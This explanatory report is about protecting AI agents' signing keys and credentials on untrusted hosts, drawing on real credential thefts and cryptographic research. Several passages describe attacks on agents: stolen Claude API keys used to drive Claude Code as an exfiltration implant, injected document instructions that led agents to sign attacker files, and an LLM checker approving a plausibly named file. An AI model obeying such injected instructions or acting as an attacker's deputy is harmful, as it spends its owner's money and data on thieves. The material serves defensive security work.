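The worm Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that appeared in September 2025, automated this kind of theft. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes how the worm searched a developer's machine for credentials, logged in to npm as that developer, and added its code to other packages. Anyone who installed those packages could be the next victim. The first wave compromised over 500 packages.

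A second wave in November 2025 compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. Datadog Security Labs estimate that it exposed the data of over 500 GitHub users in more than 150 organisations, and call this a lower bound.

One victim was Trust Wallet, which makes a browser extension for holding cryptocurrency. The company believes the November wave exposed its developers' GitHub secrets, including the key for publishing to the Chrome Web Store. The key still worked weeks later, on 24 December, when the attacker used it to publish a version of the extension that sent them users' wallet data. Trust Wallet's release process requires a manual review, but the key let the attacker publish without one. The attacker stole about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallet addresses.

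### What happens when the thief has the identity provider's key?

A thief who steals the purchasing agent's private key gains one agent's authority. The identity provider signs everybody's tokens with its own private key, and a thief who has that key can forge tokens with any field values, including any employee in *sub* and any agent in *act*. Tying tokens to keys would not help, because the thief could put a hash of their own public key in *cnf*.

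Microsoft lost a key of this kind. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes how Storm-0558, a group linked to the Chinese state, used a Microsoft key from 2016 to sign its own login tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was for consumer accounts and should not have opened company or government mailboxes, but Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, did not check which kind of account a key was for. The group could therefore get into practically any Exchange Online mailbox.

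The group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, as well as more than 500 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Its first known access was on 15 May 2023, and Microsoft invalidated the key 40 days later, on 24 June. The access may have started earlier, because the logs went back only 30 days.

Nobody has established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), the group most probably took the key from a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, which had reached a part of the network that the group later entered. In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found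 a crash dump containing the key. It still thought that operational errors had let the key leave its secure environment, but it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

The case predates widespread use of agents and does not involve one, but it is relevant because a thief who takes the key used to vouch for a company's agents can compromise all their identities at once, even if the company protects each agent's own key perfectly.

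### Who gets the blame?

A thief with the private key produces signatures as valid as the agent's own, so the card processor records that the purchasing agent bought the goods on behalf of the finance director. With an impersonation token, the processor would record only the director's name. Ganesan calls this "missing attribution" and finds it in several recent incidents. Services cannot tell an agent's actions from its human user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

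A theft makes it harder to tell who placed an order. When the company disputes a charge, the order could have come from a thief, from the real agent by mistake, or from an employee who now regrets it, and the signature is the same in each case.

The network address, time or volume of requests may help reveal that a thief is using the key. The State Department discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion through a log of mailbox access, which it had only because it paid for a premium licence. Even in that log, the suspicious activity could have passed for normal. The intruders sometimes connected from machines near their targets, probably to blend in. If the thief is the host's operator, false orders can come from the agent's own address. The operator can also edit the agent's records on the host, and those records may be the only evidence that the agent did not place an order.

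Misuse of a stolen key can look like an agent's ordinary work. In the laboratory test behind Darktrace's *Living off the AI*, researchers used stolen Claude credentials to remotely control Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which took a 1-gigabyte file out of a simulated company network. Zorz (2026) reports in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* that all of the traffic went through the same Anthropic address that the agent uses for its normal work. However, the attacker first has to compromise a developer's machine, and Darktrace tested only one platform and has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack. The credential also has to give enough access, which an ordinary API key did but an OAuth credential would not have.

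Who has to pay after a theft depends on contracts and local law, and the thefts described above had different outcomes. The developers in Mexico say Google did not offer to adjust their bill. METR had received its credits for free from the AI company. Trust Wallet chose to reimburse its users, and then had to work out who they were. It received over 5,000 claims for 2,520 addresses and said no method could distinguish victims from impostors with certainty. A wallet's owner can normally prove ownership by signing a message with its private key, but after the theft the thief could do the same.

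An agent's owner could face the same difficulty, having to show that somebody else used the key when the relying party has a valid signature and a record of the director's consent. This may be especially hard if the contract makes the owner responsible for keeping the key secret.

### Did an operator steal any of these keys?

Most of the thieves had much less power than the operator of a host.

| Case | What the attacker controlled | Operator-level control? |
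|---|---|---|
| Nx, 2025 | malware on developers' machines | no |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | malware on developers' machines | no |
| TanStack, 2026 | code on a build machine that could read another program's memory | close to it |
| METR, 2026 | an agent exposed to the internet, then a login on its machine | only after getting the key, if at all |
| Darktrace, 2026 | malware on a developer's machine, in a laboratory | no |
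| Storm-0558, 2023 | unknown | unknown |

Two other cases involve systems closer to an agent's own infrastructure, but little is public about how much control the intruders had. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy server running Flowise, a tool for building agents, and an intruder stole its credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent. SecurityWeek reported a breach at Braintrust, a company that stores its customers' keys for AI services. Braintrust said the breach affected at least one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in usage.

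None of these cases involved a machine's rightful operator, such as an administrator or a cloud company's employee, taking an agent's key. The best example of theft with operator-level control remains the BRICKSTORM intrusion, in which outsiders reached a virtualisation console and exported keys from a login server. The agencies that investigated it did not report that any of those keys belonged to agents.

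The recorded thefts give a company with a purchasing agent more reason to worry about malicious packages than about its cloud provider, but thefts that are easy to see are more likely to be recorded. GitGuardian could count the Nx credentials because the malware uploaded them to public repositories. An operator who copies a virtual machine's memory from outside can do so without leaving a trace inside it, and has no reason to publish the contents.

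## Can cryptography alone protect an agent on a hostile machine?

Researchers studied this question in the 1990s for *mobile agents*, programs without language models that travelled from one computer to another and ran on each. A user with a slow, expensive connection could send one out to compare prices on many servers, and go offline until it came back. *Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) describes an agent that looks for a flight on servers owned by competing airlines. If the agent arrives at the second airline's server with the first airline's fare in its memory, the second airline can raise the stored fare before the agent compares the two.

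Researchers called this the *malicious host* problem. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) illustrates it with a 25-line program that buys flowers from the cheapest shop. A host can copy and spend the electronic coins the program carries, or overwrite the variable that records the best shop. It can also execute the code wrongly without changing it, treating the test "is this price lower than the best so far?" as always true, so inspecting the code afterwards would reveal nothing wrong.

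Most of today's agents stay on one machine, but a purchasing agent on a rented server is in much the same position.

One early response was to detect attacks after they happened. In Hohl's protocol, each host repeats the previous host's work from the same inputs and compares the results, which roughly doubles the computation needed to run the agent. This catches an overwritten variable but not a host that supplies false inputs. It also misses a host that copies a key, because copying leaves the agent unchanged, so a company that wants to keep its signing key secret needs to prevent the theft.

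### Computing with a function the host cannot read

Many researchers believed that a program could not keep a secret from the machine running it unless the machine had tamper-resistant hardware. Sander and Tschudin disputed this in 1998 with a method called computing with encrypted functions, which Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle describe in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (2003). The program's owner encrypts a function f and sends the encrypted function, E(f), to the host. The host applies E(f) to its data x and returns an encrypted result, which the owner decrypts to get f(x).

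Suppose the company scores each offer as 3 × price + 20 × days to deliver, with the lowest score winning, and doesn't want suppliers to know the weights 3 and 20. It encrypts the weights in a way that lets anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, then sends them out. A supplier offers toner for €400 in five days. The supplier's server adds up 400 copies of the encrypted 3 and five copies of the encrypted 20, and returns the total, which the company decrypts to get 1,300. The server has calculated the score without learning it or the weights.

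Hohl listed three obstacles: the method worked only for polynomials and ratios of polynomials, nobody had implemented it, and the agent could not safely give an untrusted host a readable result. The last is the most serious for a purchasing agent, which must use the score to place an order. If the score has to go back to the company first, the company might as well place the order itself.

### A signature fused with its limits

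Sander and Tschudin had a separate idea for agents that need to sign something on the host. Hiding the key inside an ordinary signing function s is not enough, because the host can feed s any order, just as it can with a security chip. They therefore proposed joining s to a function f that turns a supplier's offer x into an order containing the owner's limits. The agent carries f and the combined function

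f_signed(x) = s(f(x)).

With an *undetachable signature*, the host can produce an order f(x) and a signature on it, but should not be able to separate the signing function s from f and use it to sign some other message.

Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson (2002) report in *A pragmatic alternative to undetachable signatures* that the concrete scheme Sander and Tschudin suggested turned out to be insecure. In *Secure Transactions with Mobile Agents in Hostile Environments*, Kotzanikolaou, Burmester and Chrissikopoulos (2000) built another scheme from RSA, an older signature method than the ECDSA in the earlier example. This scheme appeared sound to Borselius and colleagues, but they advised care because it was new.

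An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a number d. Raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time, gives back the original number. In a toy example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the finance director will allow toner orders of up to €500 until Friday.

1. The company hashes its name and these limits and gets, say, h = 5. It signs the hash: t = h^d = 5⁷ = 14, with remainders after division by 33. The agent carries h and t, and d stays with the company.
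2. A supplier offers toner for €400. The host hashes the offer, along with the names of both parties, and gets x = 4.
3. The host computes the order, h^x = 5⁴ = 31, and the signature, t^x = 14⁴ = 4.
4. The card processor receives the limits, the offer and the signature. It works out h and x for itself and checks that the signature raised to the power e equals h^x. Here 4³ = 64, which leaves 31, so the signature is valid.

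The check works because (h^d)^x equals (h^x)^d. The host therefore turns the company's signature on the limits into one that covers both the limits and an offer. To sign under looser limits, it would need the company's signature on a different h. A real RSA key uses a much larger n, because anyone can work out d when n is 33.

The arithmetic doesn't check whether the €400 offer is within the €500 limit. A host could hash an offer of €900 and produce a signature that passes the check in step 4. The scheme protects the company only if the card processor reads the limits and checks the offer against them.

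Borselius and colleagues noticed that ordinary signatures can do nearly the same job. The company makes a fresh key pair for the agent and signs a short-lived certificate containing the agent's public key and the limits. The host can steal the agent's private key, but anyone who checks the certificate will refuse an order outside the limits. They estimate that the agent needs one signature per order, while the RSA scheme needs the equivalent of two. Several designs for today's agents use mandates similar to this certificate.

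### What the host can still sign

The host can choose the worst purchase that the limits allow. If the best offer is €400, the host can ignore it and accept an accomplice's €500 offer for poor toner. The host can also read the limits, because the card processor needs them in readable form. A supplier who runs the host therefore knows that it can ask for €500. *Undetachable threshold signatures* (2001), also by Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson, proposes spreading the signing power over agents on several machines, so that one bad host cannot commit the company alone.

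The scheme also doesn't limit the number of orders. In the formula for a thief's takings, a × r × T, the limits cap each payment (a) at €500 and end the period (T) on Friday, but they don't restrict the rate (r). The host can collect 100 offers and sign them all. The company could write "one order only" into the limits, but the card processor would have to keep a record that it had already accepted one.

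The RSA scheme also almost always lets anyone who handles a finished order work out t. With the toy numbers, they know that t⁴ = 4 and that t³ = h = 5. Dividing the first by the second gives t = 4/5, which is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 leaves 4 after division by 33. A similar calculation works with full-size numbers whenever x and e have no common factor, which is nearly always the case. The private key d is still safe, but t works like a bearer token, so anyone who has it, including the supplier who received the order, can sign more orders under the same limits.

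The host can also test the agent's code on different inputs. Claessens and colleagues describe X-Cash, a 1998 scheme in which the agent carries signed code that takes an offer and returns the price the owner will pay. The signature stops a supplier from changing the code, but the supplier can run it on many offers and submit the one that pays best.

### Can the agent's program be made unreadable?

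*Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand it. An obfuscated agent could contain its private key and check each order against the limits before signing it. The company would then depend less on the card processor and could keep the limits private.

Hohl's own proposal, time-limited blackbox protection, was a modest form of this. It assumes that a skilled person can eventually understand any obfuscated program, so the agent carries an expiry date, after which relying parties reject it. If the host needs a day to find a key that works for an hour, the key has expired by the time the host finds it. Hohl conceded that nobody knew whether obfuscation could be made hard enough, how to calculate a safe expiry date, or how much slower and larger the agent would become. Claessens and colleagues later found that little was known about how to measure the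 strength of obfuscation formally. The owner has to estimate how long the fastest attacker needs, and AI models that can analyse code have probably shortened that time.

In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program perfectly. By "perfectly" they meant that an attacker should learn no more from the obfuscated code than from a sealed box that runs the program and shows only its outputs. A simplified version of their proof uses two programs. Program A contains a secret password and a secret reply. It outputs the reply when it receives the password, and 0 otherwise. Program B takes another program as input, runs it on A's password, and outputs 1 if the result is A's reply.

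An attacker with only the two sealed boxes has to guess passwords, so A seems to output 0 every time, and the attacker has no copy of A's code to give to B. An attacker with obfuscated code for A can give that code to B, however scrambled it is, and B outputs 1. The attacker therefore learns something from the obfuscated code that the sealed boxes would not reveal.

The proof uses specially constructed programs, so it rules out a universal method but does not show that a particular signing program must reveal its key. Cryptographers later studied a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. It requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, someone who sees an obfuscated version of one cannot tell which program it came from. This definition doesn't mention secrets, but obfuscation that meets it can hide a signing key in a published program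 if the signature scheme is designed for it.

For years nobody could build such an obfuscator without relying on untested mathematical assumptions. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed how to build one from four assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded. But constructions of this kind are insecure against quantum computers, as Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) note in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*. The candidates meant to resist quantum computers use mathematical structures called lattices. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), all of these candidates rest on new, non-standard assumptions, and other researchers have already broken many of those assumptions.

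Obfuscation also takes an enormous amount of computation. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate in *Diamond iO* that their design speeds up one step, previously a major bottleneck, by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, a 36-digit number. The remaining computation is still so slow that the June 2026 revision of their paper describes indistinguishability obfuscation as "far from practical". PSE's *Machina iO*, a development plan for a practical version, lists obfuscation of at least 64 bits among its aims for 2026, apparently meaning the length of the program's input. A 64-bit input holds only eight characters of plain text, which is much shorter than a toner order.

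No known result shows that obfuscation must have as much overhead as it does today. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Lu, Mazor and colleagues, proves under a standard assumption that a secure obfuscator for a program of s logic gates must add a number of gates that grows at least as fast as s/log s. For a million gates, that is about 50,000 multiplied by some constant. Obfuscators with much less overhead may therefore exist, and a company planning for the long term should not assume that today's overhead is permanent.

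### Why the agent needs help from outside the host

Even a perfect obfuscator with no overhead would not stop the host from running the program as often as it likes and learning from the results. Suppose the obfuscated agent hides the director's limit, a whole number of euros below 1,024. The host offers toner at €512 and sees whether the agent signs. Depending on the answer, it tries €256 or €768 next, and after ten runs it knows the limit exactly. The agent cannot count the attempts, because the host can start each one from a fresh copy.

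*Cryptographic security for mobile code* (Algesheimer, Cachin, Camenisch and Karjoth, 2001) gives a general argument that protecting a program whose host receives any of its output requires at least a little trust in some party other than the host. Computing with encrypted functions is safe only if the owner alone learns the result. A host that receives output can try many inputs, compare the outputs and keep the most favourable one. The argument doesn't depend on how good the encryption is, so faster computers and better mathematics will not remove the need for that trust.

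They also showed how little of that trust is needed. In their design, an online service helps the host run the program once, on one input. The design works roughly as follows.

1. The company turns its function into a *garbled circuit*, a set of logic gates in which random strings stand for 0 and 1. Each bit of the host's input has two such strings, one for each value.
2. The company encrypts all of these strings so that only the service can decrypt them, and sends them with the agent.
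3. For each bit of its offer, the host picks the encrypted string that matches and asks the service to decrypt it.
4. The service decrypts one string from each pair and refuses the other.
5. With those strings, the host can work through the circuit for that one offer. It cannot try a second offer, because it lacks the strings.

The service can't interpret the strings it handles, so it learns nothing about the function. It doesn't need to know about toner or budgets, and one service could help many companies' agents. But if the service colluded with the host, it could decrypt every string, and the host could then try any number of offers.

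Claessens and colleagues describe such a service as the software equivalent of a trusted hardware module in each host. In 1999 Hohl dismissed trusted hardware for the time being because no manufacturer made it. Processors with such protection are now common in data centres, so hardware is a more realistic choice than it was for mobile agents. A relying party, such as the card processor, can also supply part of the outside help, for example by refusing a second order under the same limits.

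### Can a language model run on data that the host cannot read?

The purchasing agent also sends budgets and supplier contracts to a language model, which requires much more computation than a signature or a scoring formula. Cryptographers have two main ways to hide a computation of this size.

*Fully homomorphic encryption* extends the method used for the encrypted weights from addition to any computation. The company would encrypt the agent's instructions and documents, and the host would run the model on them and return an encrypted answer. This would not reveal the documents or the answer to the host. However, this encryption does not show that the host ran the right model on the right instructions, so a hostile operator could still substitute others. Preventing that requires a separate proof of correct computation, which takes more computation.

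An agent also has to act on each answer before it asks for the next. When the model selects the "charge card" tool, something must decrypt that choice and call the tool. If the decryption key is on the host, the operator can read everything. If the key is on a computer the company controls, a program there decrypts the answers, holds the credentials and calls the tools. The agent then runs on that computer, and the host only does arithmetic for it. Hohl and Algesheimer's team found the same restriction, that a hidden result is useful only to someone away from the host.

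*Secure multi-party computation* divides the work among several machines with different operators. It splits each number into random-looking shares. A price of €400 could become 137 on one machine and 263 on another, and neither share reveals the price. Each machine can add two prices by adding its own shares, but the machines have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each word or so of output. Some protocols let the honest machines detect one that cheats.

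Splitting the agent's data and signing key across machines run by different operators comes closest to an agent that no single operator controls. The machines could jointly decide on an order and sign it without any of them seeing the budget or holding the whole key. The agent would then depend on the other operators, and the company would have to trust them not to pool their shares. The file store's encrypted connection normally ends at a single machine, so either the file store would have to send shares or the machines would have to decrypt the connection jointly.

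According to Forough and colleagues, both methods require 100 to 10,000 times as much computing, which they consider impractical for interactive work with models of a billion parameters or more. If the time rises in proportion, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take between about three minutes and five and a half hours. A purchasing task that needs 30 such answers would take between 100 minutes and about a week, instead of one minute.

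That range comes from earlier research and covers many models and protocols, so it is a poor guide to any particular system. At the lower end, a company could tolerate the delay for a job that runs overnight, such as checking invoices against contracts. It would also have to pay for the extra computing. If the price rose by the same factor, a one-cent answer would cost between $1 and $100.

Computing a signature takes far less arithmetic than generating a model's answer, so a company can split its signing key among several machines, none of which ever has the whole key, even when running the model that way would be impractical.

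## Is it enough to keep the key away from the agent?

Splitting a key among machines is one of several designs in which the agent never holds the key it depends on. The purchasing agent sends its request to a *signer*, a separate program, chip or service that holds the key, and gets back a signature or the result of a completed call. Remote-login software has worked this way for decades. RFC Editor's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* describes a helper program that holds a user's private keys and signs on request, so software on a remote machine can log in with a key it never sees.

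### Proxies and vaults

A *credential proxy* acts as the signer for an API key, which is only a string. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the service. The proxy usually gets its keys from a *vault*, a store built for secrets.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a proxy that their company sells. The agent receives only the name of a connection, such as "GitHub", and the proxy adds the credential to requests bound for GitHub's address. Test code in the agent's sandbox looked for credentials in its environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the headers of its own requests. It also called three websites that send back whatever they receive. It found no credential, and a real call to GitHub succeeded. All 16 security checks passed, but none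 involved an attacker who controlled the machine, or a service that redirected the proxy to another address. A second connection also leaked nothing, but it failed because the key was sent in a header and the service required it in the web address.

How much a proxy protects depends on where it runs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the proxy in a container beside the agent's and says that an attacker who takes over the agent then reaches the proxy but not the keys. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) likewise proposes a local broker that gives the agent permission for narrow actions instead of secrets. Either design can withstand a hijacked model, but an administrator on the host can read the proxy's memory as easily as the agent's. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, said in an interview that a vault on the agent's own host had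 only moved the secret (Zorz, 2026, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*).

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the proxy and its rules on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. Even someone with physical access to the agent's host then can't get the keys, but Kodathala acknowledges that someone who controls the proxy's machine can. If the same administrators run both machines, this protects the company against an intruder on the agent's host but not against those administrators.

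The agent must also have no way to act except through the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

### Chips, key services and split keys

If the relying party accepts signatures, the company can keep the private key in hardware. Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which signs without releasing its key, and Apple's computers have a similar component, the Secure Enclave. Google (2026) uses both to protect logins in Chrome. A website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if Chrome proves it has the key, so cookies copied to another computer soon expire.

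Even the operating system's kernel cannot export such a key from a TPM. But a virtual machine usually has a virtual TPM, which is software that the cloud provider runs outside the virtual machine. Whoever controls the hypervisor may be able to copy keys from that software.

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a dedicated device that stores keys, often for many machines on a network. Cloud companies rent out a similar service, called a key management service. The key is never on the agent's host, so an attacker who controls the host cannot read it. Before signing, the service checks the caller's login against an access policy, which lists who may use each key.

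Threshold signing removes the single place where a thief could find the key. As *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) explains, *n* machines each hold a key share, any *t* of them can sign together, and *t* − 1 shares reveal nothing useful about the key.

A straight line is enough to show this for two machines out of three. The private key from the toy signature, 3, is the constant term in f(x) = 3 + 5x, where we keep only remainders after division by 19. The machines receive f(1) = 8, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 18. Any two points determine the line, so the first two machines could recover the key as 2·8 − 13 = 3. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that point.

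The machines sign without reassembling the key. They exchange masked values over several rounds and jointly produce a signature that looks like any other. They must also keep the one-time number k hidden.

These designs protect against copying much better than against use:

| Design | Who can copy the key | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy on the agent's host | an administrator or anyone with more control | any program that can reach the proxy |
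| Proxy on another machine | whoever controls that machine | whoever controls the agent's host |
| Physical security chip | an attacker who defeats the chip itself | an administrator, and sometimes other programs of the same user |
| HSM or cloud key service | an attacker who defeats the device or its provider | whoever has an accepted login or can edit the access policy |
| Threshold signing | whoever controls *t* machines | whoever can get *t* machines to agree |

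### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator combines a hardware key with checks on what the agent may sign. It adapts the passkey, a key pair that a phone or computer keeps for one website. The browser, not the user, determines which site a passkey signs for, so a fake site cannot get a login for the real one.

In Ganesan's design, the authenticator is a background program that runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox and keeps its keys in secure hardware. The *runtime*, the program that launches the agent and owns its network connections, fills the browser's role by taking the web origin (essentially the site's address) from the live encrypted connection. If a prompt injection sends the purchasing agent to a fake card processor, the authenticator has no key for that origin, and the model cannot substitute another origin.

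The company registers the agent with the card processor as follows.

1. The runtime asks the processor to register the agent, and the processor returns a random number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for this agent and this processor only. It also produces signed evidence of how the hardware protects the key, tied to the random number.
3. The finance director reads a plain-language draft of the mandate, on the computer or on a phone, and signs it with a passkey.
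4. The processor verifies the evidence, the signature and the mandate, then stores the agent's public key. It can later revoke this key without affecting the agent's keys for other services.

A payment then takes five steps.

1. The agent asks to pay, and the processor sends a fresh random challenge.
2. The authenticator refuses unless the mandate is still valid and covers this processor and this action.
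3. If the mandate requires approval for such a payment, the authenticator sends a summary to the director's phone. The director's passkey signs a hash of this particular request, so nobody can reuse the approval for another.
4. The agent's key signs a record that includes the origin, the challenge, the action, a hash of the mandate, a counter and an assurance level.
5. The processor checks all of this and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

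The assurance level lets a relying party set rules without understanding every manufacturer's hardware. A card processor might require AL2 for small payments, for example, and AL2 with human approval for large ones. The levels are the four grades of key storage introduced earlier, and they protect against very different amounts of control:

- **AL0** (ordinary software): malware running as the same user can often copy the key.
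- **AL1** (the operating system's key store or a cloud workload identity): an administrator can usually get at the key or the identity.
- **AL2** (dedicated hardware): an administrator cannot copy the key but can still have it sign.
- **AL3** (a trusted execution environment): the purpose is to stop the administrator from doing either.

Ganesan expects a developer's laptop to reach AL2 and a suitable cloud machine to reach AL3. If a service accepts only older kinds of token, the authenticator can obtain one through a broker. This keeps the token from the model, but the authenticator records the action at AL1 at most.

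The Agent Authenticator has not been fully implemented, so no one has measured its speed or resistance to attack. Ganesan judges that it would have blocked the Nx and Shai-Hulud thefts, which is plausible because the malware in both cases collected credentials that ordinary programs could read, and the design leaves none on disk. But it would have helped only if npm and the other services had adopted it.

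The design also does not try to defend against an attacker with administrator or kernel rights on a developer's machine. The hardware has no record of which program requested a signature, so the authenticator serves only processes that it launched itself. It identifies them using information from the operating system, and Ganesan accepts that an administrator can defeat this check.

*AgentKernel* has a similar arrangement and a similar gap. Its "Agent Kernel" is a local security service, separate from the operating system's kernel, that holds the agent's private key. The agent receives a *handle*, a reference it can use to request signatures. While the Agent Authenticator creates a key for each service, *AgentKernel* uses one identity key for the agent. A signed card ties that key to the agent's developer, its code, its operator and where it runs.

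*AgentKernel* allows the key to be stored in several places, from an ordinary file to a trusted execution environment. An administrator could read the file. A trusted execution environment would make the key harder to copy, but the agent requesting signatures would still be outside it. The paper assumes that an attacker cannot extract the key from the Agent Kernel, and it leaves a compromised operating system out of scope.

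### A key that nobody can copy can still sign

Suppose the company adopts the Agent Authenticator with a security chip, and the director's mandate allows toner orders of up to €500 without further approval. An intruder gains administrator rights on the host.

1. The intruder waits until the authenticator has launched the purchasing agent, then inserts code into the running agent.
2. The inserted code asks to pay €480 to an accomplice who poses as a toner supplier.
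3. The authenticator finds that the request comes from a process it launched and that the mandate covers the payment. The chip signs.
4. The card processor finds the right origin, a fresh challenge and a valid signature. It pays.

The intruder's request passes every check because it has everything a request from the agent would have. With a simpler signer, the intruder wouldn't need to touch the agent, since any program with access to the signer could send the request.

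A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its authority on somebody else's behalf. An attacker can turn an agent into one without controlling the host. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, gave agents a signing tool backed by a key store that never releases its keys. They ran most tests with a software imitation of a TPM and confirmed that the system also worked with a real one. They then hid instructions in documents the agents read. When the key store was the only protection, agents running three different models signed the attacker's file in 18 of 108 trials. The agents had orders to follow all instructions, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed in ordinary use, but it shows that confining the key is not enough.

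Sambrook and Sovio added checks in front of the key store, and no attack then succeeded. The most reliable check requires the owner to register a hash of the document before the agent starts, and the signer then rejects any other document. When the owner cannot know the document in advance, a person has to approve it. A language model also checks whether each request matches the user's instructions, but it approved a file with a plausible name, "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", in all 60 trials. The purchasing agent's owner usually cannot register an order in advance, because the agent chooses the order. All these checks assume the operating system is not compromised, since whoever controls it could register a different hash.

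Attackers misused signing keys without extracting them long before AI agents existed. In 2012 Adobe found two malicious programs carrying its valid signature. Adobe kept its signing keys in HSMs, and iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware* quotes the company confirming that nobody had extracted the key. The attackers had compromised a server with access to the signing system and, according to Botezatu's *Adobe Digital Certificate Ends Up Signing Malware* (2012), submitted the programs to that system for signing.

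A theft in March 2026 followed the same pattern at much greater cost. Resolv, a company that issues a digital coin pegged to the dollar, used a private key to authorise new coins. CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* traces the theft to attackers gaining access to the company's Amazon key management service. The attackers entered Resolv's cloud account with stolen credentials that did not let them sign with the key, and access controls blocked several attempts to gain that permission. They then found a role that could edit policies and used it to add themselves to the key's access policy, according to the company's account as quoted by Index.vn (2026).

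The attackers deposited between $100,000 and $200,000, created about 80 million coins and exchanged them for other cryptocurrency worth about $24.5 million. The Record's *Hacker walks away with $24.5 million after breaching Resolv DeFi platform* cites the analysis firm Chainalysis, which found that the system enforced no limit on how many coins could be created. Chainalysis also says a key was stolen, but Resolv says the attackers gave themselves permission to use it.

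Rekt's *Resolv Labs* notes that Resolv required only one signature. If it had required several, the attackers would have had to obtain more than one. But extra signers help only if they judge each request independently. If the purchasing agent's host sends an order to five machines and each signs whatever arrives, the host's operator can get all five signatures without controlling any of those machines.

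Human signers can fail too. The security company Runtime Verification reports that Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency platform, lost $285 million in April 2026 after attackers spent weeks deceiving the people who held its keys. Drift used a *multisig*, in which each person has a separate key and the system requires several signatures. Safeheron's *The $300M Lost Post-Mortem* describes a multisig failure in which attackers collected valid signatures in advance. A waiting period should have given others time to object, but a change of settings had already reduced it to zero.

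### What does the owner still gain?

The greatest benefit of confining the key is that the theft ends soon after the intruder loses access to the host. Suppose the card processor accepts one €500 payment a minute, and the company removes an intruder after two hours but doesn't realise the intruder was using the agent's credentials. With a confined key, the intruder can make 120 payments, worth €60,000. With a copied key, the intruder can continue from another machine. If the theft goes unnoticed for 60 hours, the total is 3,600 payments, or €1.8 million.

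But the intruder must not be able to save signatures to use later. The random challenge in Ganesan's design prevents this, because the intruder cannot know a challenge before the processor issues it. Future-dated proofs for a token already issued may still work until the token expires.

A signer can also limit how often the key is used. If it allows 20 payments a day, the intruder in the example gets €10,000 instead of €60,000. Sambrook and Sovio allowed 15 signatures in each five-minute session. The signer should run on a different machine from the agent, because otherwise anyone with administrator access to the agent's host could reset the counter or remove the limit. Resolv's key was in a remote service, but there was no limit on new coins, so the attackers needed only two transactions.

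A remote signer can keep a log that the agent's operator cannot edit. According to Resolv's records, the attackers were active at 05:15, fifteen minutes before the company fully cut off their access. Ganesan's local authenticator links each log entry to the one before it and includes a summary of the log in every signed request, so each relying party holds a little evidence of what the log contained. By Ganesan's analysis, an administrator who stops the authenticator leaves a gap that others can prove. But the log would still list the intruder's €480 payment as an ordinary purchase.

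If the key is kept away from the agent, an intruder on the host cannot sell it or use it on their own machine. They can send requests through the host from anywhere, but only while they have access to it. Adobe shut down its signing system within minutes of receiving one of the malicious files, according to The Next Web (2012), and nobody had a copy of the key to sign more malware elsewhere. Adobe still planned to revoke the certificate, because shutting down the system did not invalidate the signatures it had already produced.

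### What information would let the signer refuse?

To refuse the €480 payment, the signer would need reliable answers to four questions about the request.

A signer has to identify the program requesting a signature. On the agent's host, it relies on the operating system to do this, and the operator controls the operating system. A signer on another machine has to authenticate the agent over the network, so the agent needs a credential. If that credential is on the host, the operator can still request signatures as the agent.

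A process number or user account doesn't show whether the operator has altered the prompt, the model or the code.

A chip that signs a payment after receiving only its hash has no access to the amount or the payee. *SUDP* (2026), a protocol for agents that use secrets, therefore turns each request into a standard description of the operation and shows it to the user for approval. The description has to include everything that affects what the request can do. If it left out the payee's account number, a compromised host could change the number after the user had approved the payment.

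**Does the owner want this particular action?** In Kodathala's system, users sign their messages to the agent, and every tool call must cite the latest signed message, so a stranger cannot gain the director's authority by claiming to be the director. But the citation does not show that the call does what the message asked for. An operator could wait for the director to order toner, then cite that message to make a different charge that the rules allow.

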